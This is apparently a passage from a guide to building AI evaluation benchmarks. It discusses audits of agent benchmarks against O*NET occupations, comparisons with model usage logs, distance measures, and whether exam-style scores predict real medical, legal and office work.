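A profile also has drawbacks. Each sector needs enough items for its own score, and a seller can quote only its most flattering score. The builder can limit selective quoting by publishing both the total and the full profile, with weights fixed before testing. Publishing the score for every item as well would let a hospital replace those weights with its own.

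## Auditing benchmarks against the whole labour market

An audit compares a benchmark's items with a list of work that someone else drew up, ideally one that covers every paid occupation. This can reveal work that the benchmark's own taxonomy leaves out, which a builder can't discover by checking the benchmark against that taxonomy alone. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the US labour market. It found that computing dominates the benchmarks, while management, law and engineering get very few items, although people do most of that work on computers.

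### The procedure

The auditor first picks an outside taxonomy and the level at which to compare. A language model then assigns each benchmark item to the categories it fits, and people check a sample of the assignments. Finally, the auditor compares each category's share of the items with its share of the labour market.

Wang and colleagues built two trees from O*NET. The domain tree starts with 23 job families, such as legal or healthcare occupations, and divides them into occupations and tasks. It includes all 1,016 O*NET occupations, of which 743 have tasks that involve a computer. The skill tree uses O*NET's work activities, which describe what people do in any job. It has four broad categories (information input, mental processes, interacting with others and work output), nine groups and 41 specific activities, such as "Getting Information".

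GPT-5 received each item's instruction and the list of categories, and chose every category that applied. For example, checking how a company has classified its expenses counts as both financial work and office support, and involves all four broad kinds of skill.

The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, but many are nearly alike. WebShop, a test of online shopping, has 12,251. Wang and colleagues therefore drew items from each benchmark in batches of five until new batches raised its coverage by less than 0.1 percent. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that this usually meant about 300 items from a larger benchmark. The team mapped 10,288 items in total.

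They tested the stopping rule by shuffling each sample 500 times and reapplying the rule each time. For WebShop, it stopped after about 14 items on average. For GDPval, it used all 220 public tasks every time, so more tasks of the same kind might have covered more categories.

### What the 43 benchmarks test

The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding while ignoring 92% of the US* gives counts from the paper's charts. Computer and mathematical occupations, mostly programming, account for 8,622 of 19,179 examples (45%) but 7.6% of US employment, according to Wang and colleagues. They contrast these occupations with three job families that are largely digital but get little attention.

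| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The 7.6% figure for computing may be its share of digital work only, since the team also calculated how much of each occupation is digital. It is probably not a share of all employment, because the same charts show 5.2 million people in computing, or about 3.4% of the more than 150 million jobs in the United States. Computing is heavily overrepresented either way, since it accounts for 45% of the benchmark examples, about six times the higher share and thirteen times the lower one. The other 55% of examples fall outside computing, so the benchmarks don't ignore the other 92% of the labour market, contrary to what The Decoder's title suggests.

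The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. They concentrate on "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", and hardly test interaction with other people. The Decoder reports 6,840 examples for working with computers and none for guiding and motivating subordinates.

Wang and colleagues stress that the two favoured skills together make up less than 5% of employment, although the figures they give for each, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the team spread employment across 41 skills according to how important each is in each job, so a pair of skills would average about 4.9% in total. The lack of items on working with people is better evidence of a gap.

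Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders favoured computing because programming tasks are easy to describe and a program can check the results. Some might defend the imbalance because people can use software to do many other kinds of work, so progress in programming could help elsewhere. Wang and colleagues reply that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to other fields. A model that can write a program to search contracts may still misread a change-of-control clause.

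### Coverage depends on the level

Wang and colleagues calculate coverage, the share of categories with at least one item, separately for each tree. Across all 43 benchmarks, they report coverage of 56.5% for domains and 85.4% for skills. They don't state which level of each tree they used, but the figures suggest that they counted the 23 job families and the 41 skills, since 13/23 is 56.5% and 35/41 is 85.4%. For individual benchmarks, every domain figure is also a multiple of 1/23, and all but three of the skill figures are multiples of 1/41. The other three are multiples of 1/9, so the team may have used the middle level of the skill tree for those benchmarks.

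The paper's appendix has a second set of coverage figures, which are much higher for some benchmarks. GDPval's domain coverage is 77.0% in the appendix and 47.8% in the main results. The appendix uses a method from ecology that estimates the number of unseen species from the number seen only once or twice. Its figures therefore appear to measure how much of a benchmark's own range the sample reached, not how much of the labour market the benchmark covers.

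If the 56.5% refers to job families, one item about a lawyer's work is enough for the whole legal family to count as covered.

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) give figures that show how much the level matters. Their BusinessCaseBench has 615 questions from 238 business school cases, and they labelled each question with O*NET activities at three levels.

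| Level of O*NET activity | Activities in O*NET | Activities in BusinessCaseBench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 41 | 24 | 59% |
| Intermediate | 332 | 55 | 17% |
| Detailed | Over 2,000 | 108 | About 5% |

All three percentages describe the same questions, so a comparison between two benchmarks makes sense only at the same level.

GDPval has the widest coverage of any single benchmark in the audit by Wang and colleagues, with 11 of the 23 job families and 24 of the 41 skills. Its lead is narrow, because GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, also covers 11 families, though only 11 skills, and TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm, covers 23 skills.

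GDPval also offers a way to test the audit, because its builders recorded the occupation for every task. The 44 occupations belong to 13 of the 23 job families, including personal care, where the official classification puts concierges. The audit found only 11 of these families in GDPval, probably because GPT-5 assigned some tasks by their content instead of by who would do them. For example, it might have counted a concierge's travel plan as office work. The audit's total for all 43 benchmarks was 13 families, the same number that GDPval covers alone by its own labels, which suggests that the total is somewhat low.

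### Coverage of each occupation

Patel and colleagues also report how much of each occupation their questions test. For each occupation, they list the relevant intermediate activities and count those with at least three questions. They classify coverage as high, medium or low, with the boundaries at two thirds and one third of the activities.

| Occupation | Relevant activities tested | Average score of three models |
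|---|---|---|
| Credit analyst | 5 of 6 | 0.86 |
| Financial analyst | 7 of 14 | 0.84 |
| Claims adjuster | 4 of 15 | 0.82 |
| Operations research analyst | 2 of 13 | 0.97 |
| Market research analyst | 1 of 11 | 0.93 |

The models seem best suited to the work of an operations research analyst, but their score covers only 2 of that occupation's 13 activities. The credit analyst score is lower but more useful to an employer. GDPval publishes results by occupation without reporting what fraction of a nurse's or a lawyer's activities its tasks cover.

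The method counts an activity with as few as three questions, which can't measure it precisely. It also weights all activities equally, regardless of how long they take or how serious a mistake could be. One question can contribute to the scores of many occupations. Customs brokers and human resources managers both score 0.91 on 101 questions, probably because most of the questions are the same. Treating these as two separate results would overstate the evidence.

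Patel and colleagues call their mapping indicative because O*NET's activities overlap and some fit the case questions only loosely. A benchmark builder could still add the fraction to any table of results by occupation with little extra work.

### Checking the mapping

Wang and colleagues report that a human check of 90 sampled mappings found agreement of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. The appendix instead describes three graduate students checking 20 items from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Both versions suggest that the model got most assignments right.

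Checking a random sample of 90 items is good enough for computing, which is a large category, but it can't show whether the legal figure is right. Law accounts for only 0.3% of the 19,179 examples, or about 58, so the sample would probably contain one legal item or none. Mistakes in large categories can also distort the totals for small ones. If 1% of the examples labelled as computing belonged to law, the legal total would more than double.

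An auditor can deal with this by checking a fixed number of items from each category, including small ones. To find legal items that the model put in other categories, the auditor can search those categories for words such as "contract" or "court" and check the matches too. The people checking should assign categories before they see the model's answer, because it is easier to accept a plausible category than to think of a better one. In the appendix's check, the students graded the model's choices.

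Some disagreements about how to classify a task have no right answer. Building a music recommendation system could count as media work or as programming, depending on whether the auditor looks at the product or the method. Wang and colleagues found such cases mainly in ColBench and GAIA, where the instructions give little detail about the working context. An auditor who writes down a rule for these cases in advance, such as "classify by the occupation that would normally do this", will at least get consistent shares.

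### Shares of what?

The results include 19,179 examples, nearly twice the 10,288 items that the team mapped, probably because an item counts once for each job family it involves. Over three quarters of the items map to more than one family. If so, the 45% for computing is its share of all assignments to families, and the share of items that involve some computing could be much higher.

The sampling also affects the shares. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) hold 68% of the 72,342 tasks but supply 14% of the mapped items. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure what benchmark builders have worked on, since 12,000 similar shopping tasks don't represent 40 times the effort of 300. But it also means that most large benchmarks count about equally, and that adding or removing one can noticeably change the results. For example, three of the 43 benchmarks are versions of SWE-bench,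 which tests models on fixing software. Counting them as one would lower the share for computing.

Adding a single benchmark can substantially change a field's share. For example, the audit doesn't include Harvey's legal benchmark, which has 1,250 agent tasks. Sampling 300 of them under the same rule would have raised the legal share from 0.3% to nearly 2%. Wang and colleagues plan to add new benchmarks to their website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, so a builder looking for gaps should check the current version.

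### What an audit of agent benchmarks leaves out

Wang and colleagues included only benchmarks in which a model acts in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, over several steps. This excludes most of the legal and medical tests described earlier, including LegalBench and MedQA. The 0.3% for law therefore shows only that few agent benchmarks test legal work. They acknowledge that many of the neglected fields already have good tests of single steps, and argue for combining these with agent benchmarks because a model that can answer a question about a clause may not be able to review the whole document.

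*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) suggests that including question sets in the audit would not close all the gaps. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, mapped 452 public benchmarks of all kinds to the same 41 O*NET activities. Only 24 activities had any benchmark, and the other 17 were mainly physical or managerial.

The 452 benchmarks cover fewer activities than the 43 do, but the two studies assigned benchmarks to activities differently. Hudson assigned each benchmark as a whole to the activities it mainly measures, about four on average. Wang and colleagues looked at individual items and counted every activity involved. A benchmark in which a few items require negotiation would count towards negotiation in their audit, but probably not in Hudson's. Wang and colleagues also included two benchmarks of physical work.

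Hudson's results suggest that question sets fill few of the gaps in managing people. They don't show how well benchmarks cover law or medicine, because the 41 activities apply to every profession. To find that out, someone would also have to map the question sets to job families.

### Which labour market figures to compare with

Benchmark coverage can be matched to employment or to total pay. Wang and colleagues compare the benchmarks with both, and the two measures rank job families differently. Office and administrative support has the most workers, at 18.2 million, but management has the highest total pay. Wang and colleagues also had a model label each O*NET task as digital or physical, so a third option is to count only the digital part of each job.

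The choice can reverse the conclusion. In an invented example, care work employs 10 million people who earn $40,000 each and do 20% of their work on a computer. Management employs 5 million who earn $120,000 each and do 80% of their work on a computer. A benchmark gives half its items to each.

| Target | Care work's share | Management's share | Care work in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 67% | 33% | Underrepresented |
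| Amount of digital work | 33% | 67% | Overrepresented |
| Pay for digital work | 14% | 86% | Heavily overrepresented |

For a text model, the amount of digital work is usually a better target than the number of workers, because matching the number of workers would require many items on cooking, cleaning and driving. However, the digital-work target reflects what people do on computers today and depends on a model's labels for what is digital. None of the three targets accounts for harm, and neither does GDPval's wage ranking.

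Matching shares also isn't enough to make a benchmark representative. Wang and colleagues point out that an item can be relevant to a job but leave out most of what makes the job difficult. In their sample, 27.0% of the tasks needed only one skill. If a builder raised the share of management items by adding hundreds of short questions about meeting schedules, the audit would show an improvement, but the benchmark would still not test resolving disputes or setting budgets.

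### When the author supplies the taxonomy

*Agents' Last Exam*, the Berkeley benchmark of computer use, includes an audit of 16 earlier benchmarks, and 13 of its 55 subdomains appeared in none of them. Sun and colleagues compared the subdomains with the benchmarks' published categories, such as exam subjects or occupations, rather than with individual items. Their results for single benchmarks differ considerably from those of Wang and colleagues.

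| Benchmark | Content | Of Sun and colleagues' 55 subdomains | Of Wang and colleagues' 23 job families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional assignments | 16 (29%) | 11 (48%) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 14 (25%) | 5 (22%) |
| SWE-bench | Software repairs | 5 (9%) | 3 (13%) |
| OSWorld | Desktop applications | 5 (9%) | 7 (30%) |
| WebArena | Simulated websites | 4 (7%) | 9 (39%) |

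Percentages should be lower with 55 categories than with 23, but the two audits also rank the benchmarks differently. The Remote Labor Index is far broader than WebArena in one audit and narrower in the other. Wang and colleagues had only nine of the index's projects to map, while Sun and colleagues used the categories of Upwork, the freelance marketplace that the projects came from. Relying on published categories means counting everything a benchmark is meant to cover, even categories with hardly any items. Mapping the items themselves avoids that problem but can miss work that isn't in the available sample.

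*Agents' Last Exam* covers all 55 of its own subdomains, but this is close to guaranteed because its builders drew up the list and then looked for tasks to fill it. GDPval covers all 44 of its own occupations for the same reason.

The list may also understate other benchmarks' coverage. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini screen O*NET's 1,016 entries for suitable digital work, then merged close variants, which left 117 occupations. Wang and colleagues counted 743 occupations with at least some computer tasks. An earlier benchmark may get no credit for work in the many occupations that the stricter screening removed. Sun and colleagues also added four subdomains for newer kinds of work that the official classification doesn't yet include. If all four were among the 13 empty subdomains, nine of the other 51 would be empty, or 18% instead of 24%.

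Someone deciding what to build next could still start from the list of 13 empty subdomains. But it needs support from a list that neither team wrote before it can show that one benchmark is broader than another. Sun and colleagues could map each of their own tasks and each of GDPval's to the 23 job families, using the same model and rules. They could also report how many of GDPval's 44 occupations their tasks cover. If their benchmark still proved broader, the result would no longer depend on how they drew the subdomains.

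### Covering many occupations through shared skills

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares several authors with the 43-benchmark audit, tried to represent a large part of the labour market with only 16 tasks. The researchers wanted to record people and agents doing the same assignments on a computer, and they could not afford more tasks because they hired three professionals for each one.

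Researchers started with 18,796 task statements in O*NET and kept the 2,131 that involve computers, which came from 287 occupations. They then chose five skills that many of these occupations share and that an agent could plausibly take over: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. For each skill, they selected or wrote tasks in different settings. The data analysis tasks, for example, include predicting share prices and checking attendance records.

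The 16 tasks are estimated to represent the 287 occupations and 71.9% of their daily tasks. For each skill, estimated coverage ranges from 70.1% to 95.2% of employment in the occupations that use it. These figures are high because the skill categories are broad. The 71.9% is the share of O*NET tasks that need at least one of the five skills, not the share that resembles one of the 16 tasks. A press release and a custody report would both count as writing, but a model's success at the first is weak evidence that it can do the second.

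The approach suits a study of how people and agents work, where each recording is expensive and the patterns may be similar across jobs. The researchers found, for example, that agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even design tasks that people did visually. The builder of a benchmark that will report scores by profession needs evidence that performance in one occupation carries over to another. A pilot like the one described earlier, with items on the same skill for each of several occupations, could provide it. If scores vary a lot between occupations, the builder has to test each occupation separately.

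## Comparing the taxonomy with real use, and revising it

Language model use is spread across occupations differently from employment. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), tasks from computing and mathematical occupations make up roughly 30% of the use of its model, Claude, although these occupations employ 4% of US workers. Management employs 7% of workers but accounts for 4% of sessions. A benchmark weighted by employment can therefore be a poor match for what people ask models to do.

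### Three possible targets

A taxonomy can represent the work people do, the work they now give to models, or the work they may soon give them. These can differ widely. Nurses, for example, write handover notes at the end of every shift, so the notes make up a large part of a hospital's paperwork. But if the hospital's chatbot can't open patients' records, hardly anyone will ask it to write these notes, and someone reading the usage log could conclude that they don't matter. Once the chatbot can open the records, handover notes could become one of its most common requests within weeks.

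Anthropic uses several measures of "exposure" that help distinguish the targets. Observed exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. Theoretical exposure is the share that a language model could do in principle. Anticipated exposure is the share of their own tasks that surveyed workers expect AI to handle in 12 months.

Future use is the hardest of these to measure. Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to data on how the respondents use Claude. Close to 60% of respondents expected AI to handle more of their work in a year than it could at the time. But the expected increase was about the same in lightly and heavily exposed occupations, so a builder can't use the survey to justify adding legal cells before medical ones. The survey also reached only people who already use Claude. A hospital would learn more from its own plans, such as which systems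 it intends to connect to the chatbot.

How closely a taxonomy should match current use depends on the claim the score should support, as with sectors and weights. A hospital choosing a model for this year should match the taxonomy to its current requests. A benchmark that has to last several years needs some items for work that nobody gives to a model yet, and the builder should label them so readers can look at them separately.

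### How private conversations become categories

OpenAI publishes statistics on consumer use of ChatGPT, called Signals. The first version drew on 100,000 messages a month from adult users. Software removed personal details, and language models then labelled the messages so that no researcher had to read them. One label records whether a message seems likely to be part of someone's work. The prompt for this label includes two examples, rewriting an HR complaint, which counts as work, and asking whether ice reduces pimples, which doesn't. Another label matches the message to one of O*NET's intermediate work activities.

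To protect users, OpenAI adds random noise to the counts, which makes it hard to learn anything about a particular message. It also pools rare activities as "Other", which hides the activities that a builder is most likely to have missed. Small shares would be imprecise even without the noise. An activity with 0.1% of messages would appear about 100 times in a month's sample, and chance alone would typically move that count by about ten. OpenAI publishes activity shares only for the United States, so the counts behind them are even smaller.

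Anthropic also groups requests without starting from a fixed list. In this method, a model typically summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model names each group. The groups can reveal work that O*NET doesn't describe, but their boundaries may change with each run. A builder can use them to look for missing scenarios, and use O*NET categories to compare years or companies.

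Other labels describe the request rather than its subject. Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation, including how complex the task was, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. The June report adds the type of output. In work conversations, 20% of the outputs were documents and reports, 9% were explanations and 7% were email drafts. A benchmark made up entirely of multiple-choice questions would resemble little of this work.

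*Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, labels the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If a nurse asks how to set up an infusion pump, the nurse's goal is to operate equipment, but the model's action is to teach. A benchmark item tests the action, while the goal helps define the scenario. A builder who records only the goal could classify the request as operating equipment, which a text model can't do, and discard it.

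The unit of counting can matter as much as the labels. Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median session in Claude Code, its programming agent, took a single prompt from the user. Counting messages would give the chat 13 times as much weight for the same kind of result. Agents can also inflate task counts. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) explains that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller requests, which are then labeled as distinct tasks. The best unit for a benchmark is usually one finished assignment, because that is what an item represents.

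### Health, law and finance in the usage reports

The companies give clearer figures for computing than for health, law or finance. None of these three has its own category in OpenAI's public topics. OpenAI's classifier identifies questions about health, fitness, beauty and self-care, but in the published data OpenAI merges them with tutoring and how-to advice under "Practical Guidance".

Most published evidence on these fields is about growth in use. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks on consumer accounts. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that weekly enterprise use of Codex, its agent for programming and other computer work, had grown 108-fold in legal work since February, compared with fivefold in engineering. Lawyers could still be a small group of users, since growth from 2 users to 216 would also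 be 108-fold.

According to TechInformed, an OpenAI working paper found that large shares of ChatGPT's enterprise users do legal work and financial or tax tasks. These shares measure how many users do each kind of task, not how often they do it, so someone who asks one tax question a week counts as much as an accountant who asks fifty.

Many requests don't reveal the user's profession. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* linked messages to the roles ChatGPT Business users gave when they signed up, and found that 16.8% of work messages concerned tasks from another occupation. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* adds that these made up over 40% of the messages left after removing shared activities, such as writing and scheduling, which implies that at least 58% of the messages were about shared activities. Even if a log contains many contract questions,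 we therefore can't conclude that many lawyers asked them.

A hospital, law firm or bank that wants the taxonomy to match its own use should sample its own requests. Having staff sort 500 recent requests into the taxonomy's cells will be more useful than a worldwide figure for the share of "health" requests, which would combine requests from doctors with those from people asking about their own symptoms.

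### Measuring the distance

Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of shares are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding shares. The table compares a hypothetical benchmark with the use it is meant to represent.

| Sector | Share of items | Share of use | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| Law | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| Finance | 10% | 30% | 20 |

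The differences add up to 80 percentage points, and half of that gives a distance of 0.40. The builder would have to move 40% of the items to other sectors to match real use. The sum is halved because it counts each of these items twice, once where there are too many and once where there are too few. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the items and real use have no cell in common.

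Factual questions make up 80% of the items in the hospital's original benchmark but 10% of requests, and the distance is 0.70. The hospital should also report the share of use that falls in empty cells, which is 10% because the benchmark has no items for letters to insurers. Reweighting the items could correct the mix among the other four cells, but it can't make up for the empty one.

Some requests won't fit any cell. The builder should list these in an extra row, even though the benchmark has no items for it, because leaving them out would make the taxonomy look more complete than it is.

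The distance also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides the work. If the hospital merged factual questions and discharge summaries into one cell, the distance would fall from 0.70 to 0.50 even if the items stayed the same. Merging cells can never increase the distance, so two distances are comparable only when they use the same cells.

Small samples can make the distance look larger than it is. Even if a benchmark matched the hospital's mix of five kinds of request exactly, a sample of 100 requests would show a distance of about 0.08 on average by chance. With 100 equally common cells and 1,000 requests, it would be about 0.13. A builder should calculate this baseline before treating a distance as evidence of a mismatch.

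### A comparison for questions about climate change

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared 6,070 real queries sent to language models with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that models generated from textbooks. A language model gave each question up to three ranked labels for each of its topic, the user's intent and the expected form of answer. Higher-ranked labels had more weight (3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 when there were three).

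| What they compared | More common in the benchmark | More common in real queries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Atmospheric science and climate processes | Climate policy, energy transition | About 63 points for atmospheric science |
| Intent | Looking up a fact | General advice, practical writing | About 40 points for fact lookup |
| Answer form | Single values, brief statements, multiple choice | Paragraphs, lists | Up to 37 points for one form |

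Liu and colleagues measured similarity with the cosine of the angle between two sets of shares, which is 1 when the shares are identical. The cosine can make a poor match look good. In the health, law and finance example above, it is 0.72 even though 40% of the items are in the wrong category. Total variation distance is at least as large as the largest gap in any single category, so for the climate questions it is at least about 0.63 for topic, 0.40 for intent and 0.37 for answer form.

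The differences in intent and form remained when the comparison included only questions about atmospheric science. Adding climate policy questions that still asked for facts would therefore fix only part of the problem. A legal benchmark with the right mix of practice areas could also differ from real use in intent or form, so the builder should measure the distance for tags such as document type as well as for the cells.

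The conclusion about "current benchmarks" is too broad, because the study compares real queries with only one benchmark, ClimaQA. ClimaQA is meant to test graduate-level climate science, so it would be surprising if its questions matched what the public asks. That also makes it the wrong test for choosing a chatbot to answer the public's questions.

The study also found that questions people asked each other on Reddit had a similar mix of topics, intents and forms to those they asked models. A builder without a log could therefore try using questions that people already put to professionals, such as messages to a hospital's enquiry desk. It would be wise to check the match on a small sample of real requests to models, because people may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't post on a forum, and vice versa.

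### Six common uses

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, looked for uses shared across professions. They started with tasks from a study of 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, and grouped those where ChatGPT seemed likely to save the most time. This gave six uses: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text or other content, and finding information. They then checked the list against more than four million Claude prompts that Anthropic had mapped to O*NET tasks. The 100 most common tasks accounted for just over half of the prompts, and all 100 fitted at least one of the six uses.

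Miller and Tang found a suitable benchmark for only four of the six. They chose from benchmarks that leading developers reported for new models. Ten of the 19 they list test programming or mathematics, which helps to explain the gaps.

The six uses are broad enough that almost any office task fits one of them, so the good fit with Claude's prompts is weak evidence that they are the right six. Because many tasks fit several uses, the shares add up to more than 100%, and a builder can't use them directly to calculate a distance. The uses work better as tags. The hospital could tag each item with uses such as summarising or reviewing, and would notice that it has many items for writing letters but none for checking a letter that a doctor has already written.

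### What logs leave out

A log covers only one provider's customers using particular products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The omission is large, since by June Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output, measured in tokens (the small units of text that models process).

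Confidential work is missing for a different reason. If a bank forbids staff to paste loan files into a chatbot, the log will contain none, however useful a model might be for reading them. The bank may be considering a private system for exactly this work.

What people use models for depends partly on what models already do well. In Anthropic's survey, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Many respondents named judgement and management as things AI lacks. A benchmark matched to these logs would contain few management items, so a model that did this work well would score only slightly higher for it. Records of failure can help correct this. *Working with AI* measured how often Copilot completed each activity. Activities that people often attempt but models rarely complete are good candidates for more items.

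Timing can also distort a sample. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related requests to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Medical questions and requests for investment advice make up a larger share of use at weekends, and many of them are personal, so a log that includes weekends may exaggerate professional demand in health and finance. The mix of tasks also changes over longer periods. In Anthropic's data, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because programming moved to other products. A builder should use a full year of requests where possible, or at least compare the same months in different years.

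The most serious limit of matching a benchmark to real use is that it can miss rare cases. Suppose one request in 2,000 to the hospital's chatbot mentions symptoms of a heart attack. A benchmark of 200 items drawn at random from the log would have a 90% chance of containing none. The hospital should set a minimum number of items for such cases, even though the benchmark will then match the log slightly less closely.

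### Whether exam scores predict work on patients

Even a benchmark with a perfect mix of scenarios may still fail to predict how well a model does at work. Test designers use the term "criterion validity" for how well scores agree with an outcome outside the test. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* tested this for MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, the researchers found ten patients whose notes contained that answer in the doctor's assessment and plan. They compared models' accuracy on the questions with their accuracy on the patients' cases.

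| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Cases where the MedQA answer was right | Cases where it was wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

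The paper compares the second and third columns of results and concludes that a correct exam answer adds little. But the overall accuracy in that comparison includes the cases where the model had answered the matching exam question correctly. The last column shows accuracy on the remaining cases, calculated from the other three columns on the assumption that every question has the same number of cases. On average, models were right in 45% of cases when they had answered the matching question correctly and in about 23% when they hadn't. Exam results therefore helped somewhat to predict which cases a model would get right, although hardly at all for GPT-4.

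The exam was much less useful for choosing a model. Llama 3 came second to last on the exam and first on the patients. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.06. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. The result therefore doesn't prove that the exam is useless for choosing a model, but it does mean that a hospital couldn't have relied on it.

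Several features of the test may have weakened the link. A shared drug or diagnosis doesn't make two cases equally difficult, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. Compared with the records, MedQA also has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, and its cases contain far fewer medical concepts than real notes, which are full of irrelevant detail. These models are now old, but a hospital could repeat the test with current ones. The paper suggests that hospitals run public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, which would keep the records private.

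### Evidence from law and office work

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) allows a similar comparison for law. It describes a model that Thomson Reuters trained for legal, tax and journalistic work, and compares it with nine others on tests that include legal questions from real human interactions. Kimi K3 had the second-highest score of the ten on LegalBench, at 83.3, but by far the lowest on the real questions, at 61.4. The other nine scored between 84.3 and 89.2 on the real questions, and the correlation between their scores on the two tests was only about 0.2.

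This may be partly because the nine were so close together that there was little difference for LegalBench to predict. Thomson Reuters also has an interest in a comparison that favours its own product. A good answer to a client's question is also not the same as a good outcome for the client, which could take a law firm years to observe.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three office-work benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI. The scores below are from February 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

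| Benchmark | Average time for a person | What the model receives | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Only what it needs | 74% as good as or better than the expert |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | The relevant files among many others | 30% of tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Only what it needs | 4% at least as good as the freelancer |

Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they don't think even near-perfect scores would mean that models could take over whole jobs. Like GDPval, the other two benchmarks are limited to one request and one attempt, and none of the three includes the company policies and strategy that employees have to keep in mind. High scores would instead suggest a change like the one in programming, where people spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

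This reading of the tasks seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about their realism, not a measurement. Testing it would require comparing the scores with results in workplaces and accounting for the software around the model. Brand and Burnham suspect that the tools supplied in APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index made models look weaker than they were, so a company with better tools might get better results than the scores predict.

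Average scores can also hide the failures that matter most in practice. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 scripts for a statistical problem that teams of experts had tackled in a 2016 competition. Each script had to analyse 7,700 datasets. Three scripts failed to run, and eight did about as well as the mid-ranked human teams. Two others produced average errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations.

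Anyone would notice an error that large. Another script was off by about three standard deviations, which is very large in statistics but could look plausible in a report. The study covers one task and one model that newer ones have overtaken, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current models. Builders can still use its method by running the same item several times and reporting the worst result along with the average.

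### A check that one organisation can run

Without waiting for a published study, the hospital could test two or three models on both the benchmark and 100 recent requests from each cell. Clinicians who don't know which model wrote a draft would decide whether they could sign it after minor changes. If the same model does best on referral letters in both the benchmark and the clinicians' review, that supports using the benchmark score for referral letters. If the results differ, the hospital should check the benchmark items before looking for a better model.

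After deployment, the hospital can record how long staff spend on each draft, what they correct and which serious mistakes they find. It should also keep the model's original drafts, because staff may check the riskiest letters most carefully. Few mistakes would then reach patients even if the model made many, and a cell where the model performs poorly would look safe if judged only by the final letters.

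The results also depend on the people using the model. In the pilot trial of referrals and discharge summaries, clinicians working with a model did better than either the clinicians or the model alone. A benchmark that scores only the model's draft can't predict that difference, which may vary with training, workload and how easily staff can spot a mistake.

### When to change the taxonomy

Each of these checks can justify revising the taxonomy. The builder should set the triggers for revision, like the weights, before seeing any results. The thresholds below are only examples.

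| Change | Possible trigger |
|---|---|
| Add a cell | More than 2% of requests fit no cell for two quarters in a row, or a serious mistake occurs in work outside the list |
| Split a cell | Models score very differently on two parts of it, and a reader would act on the difference |
| Merge two cells | Trained sorters can't tell them apart, and no decision depends on the distinction |
| Retire a cell | The organisation has stopped doing the work |
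| Replace an item | The law has changed, a source has disappeared or the answer has become public |

A cell is worth keeping even when every model scores close to the maximum. It no longer helps to rank models, but a later version of a model could still get worse at the work. The builder can keep a few of the cell's items to check for such a decline and spend the remaining effort on harder ones.

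Items can go out of date quickly. In GDPval's public set, Brand and Burnham found two tasks that relied on web pages no longer available, and about 5% that were written as if at a date now past. One of these requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can now look up what happened, which makes the task easier.

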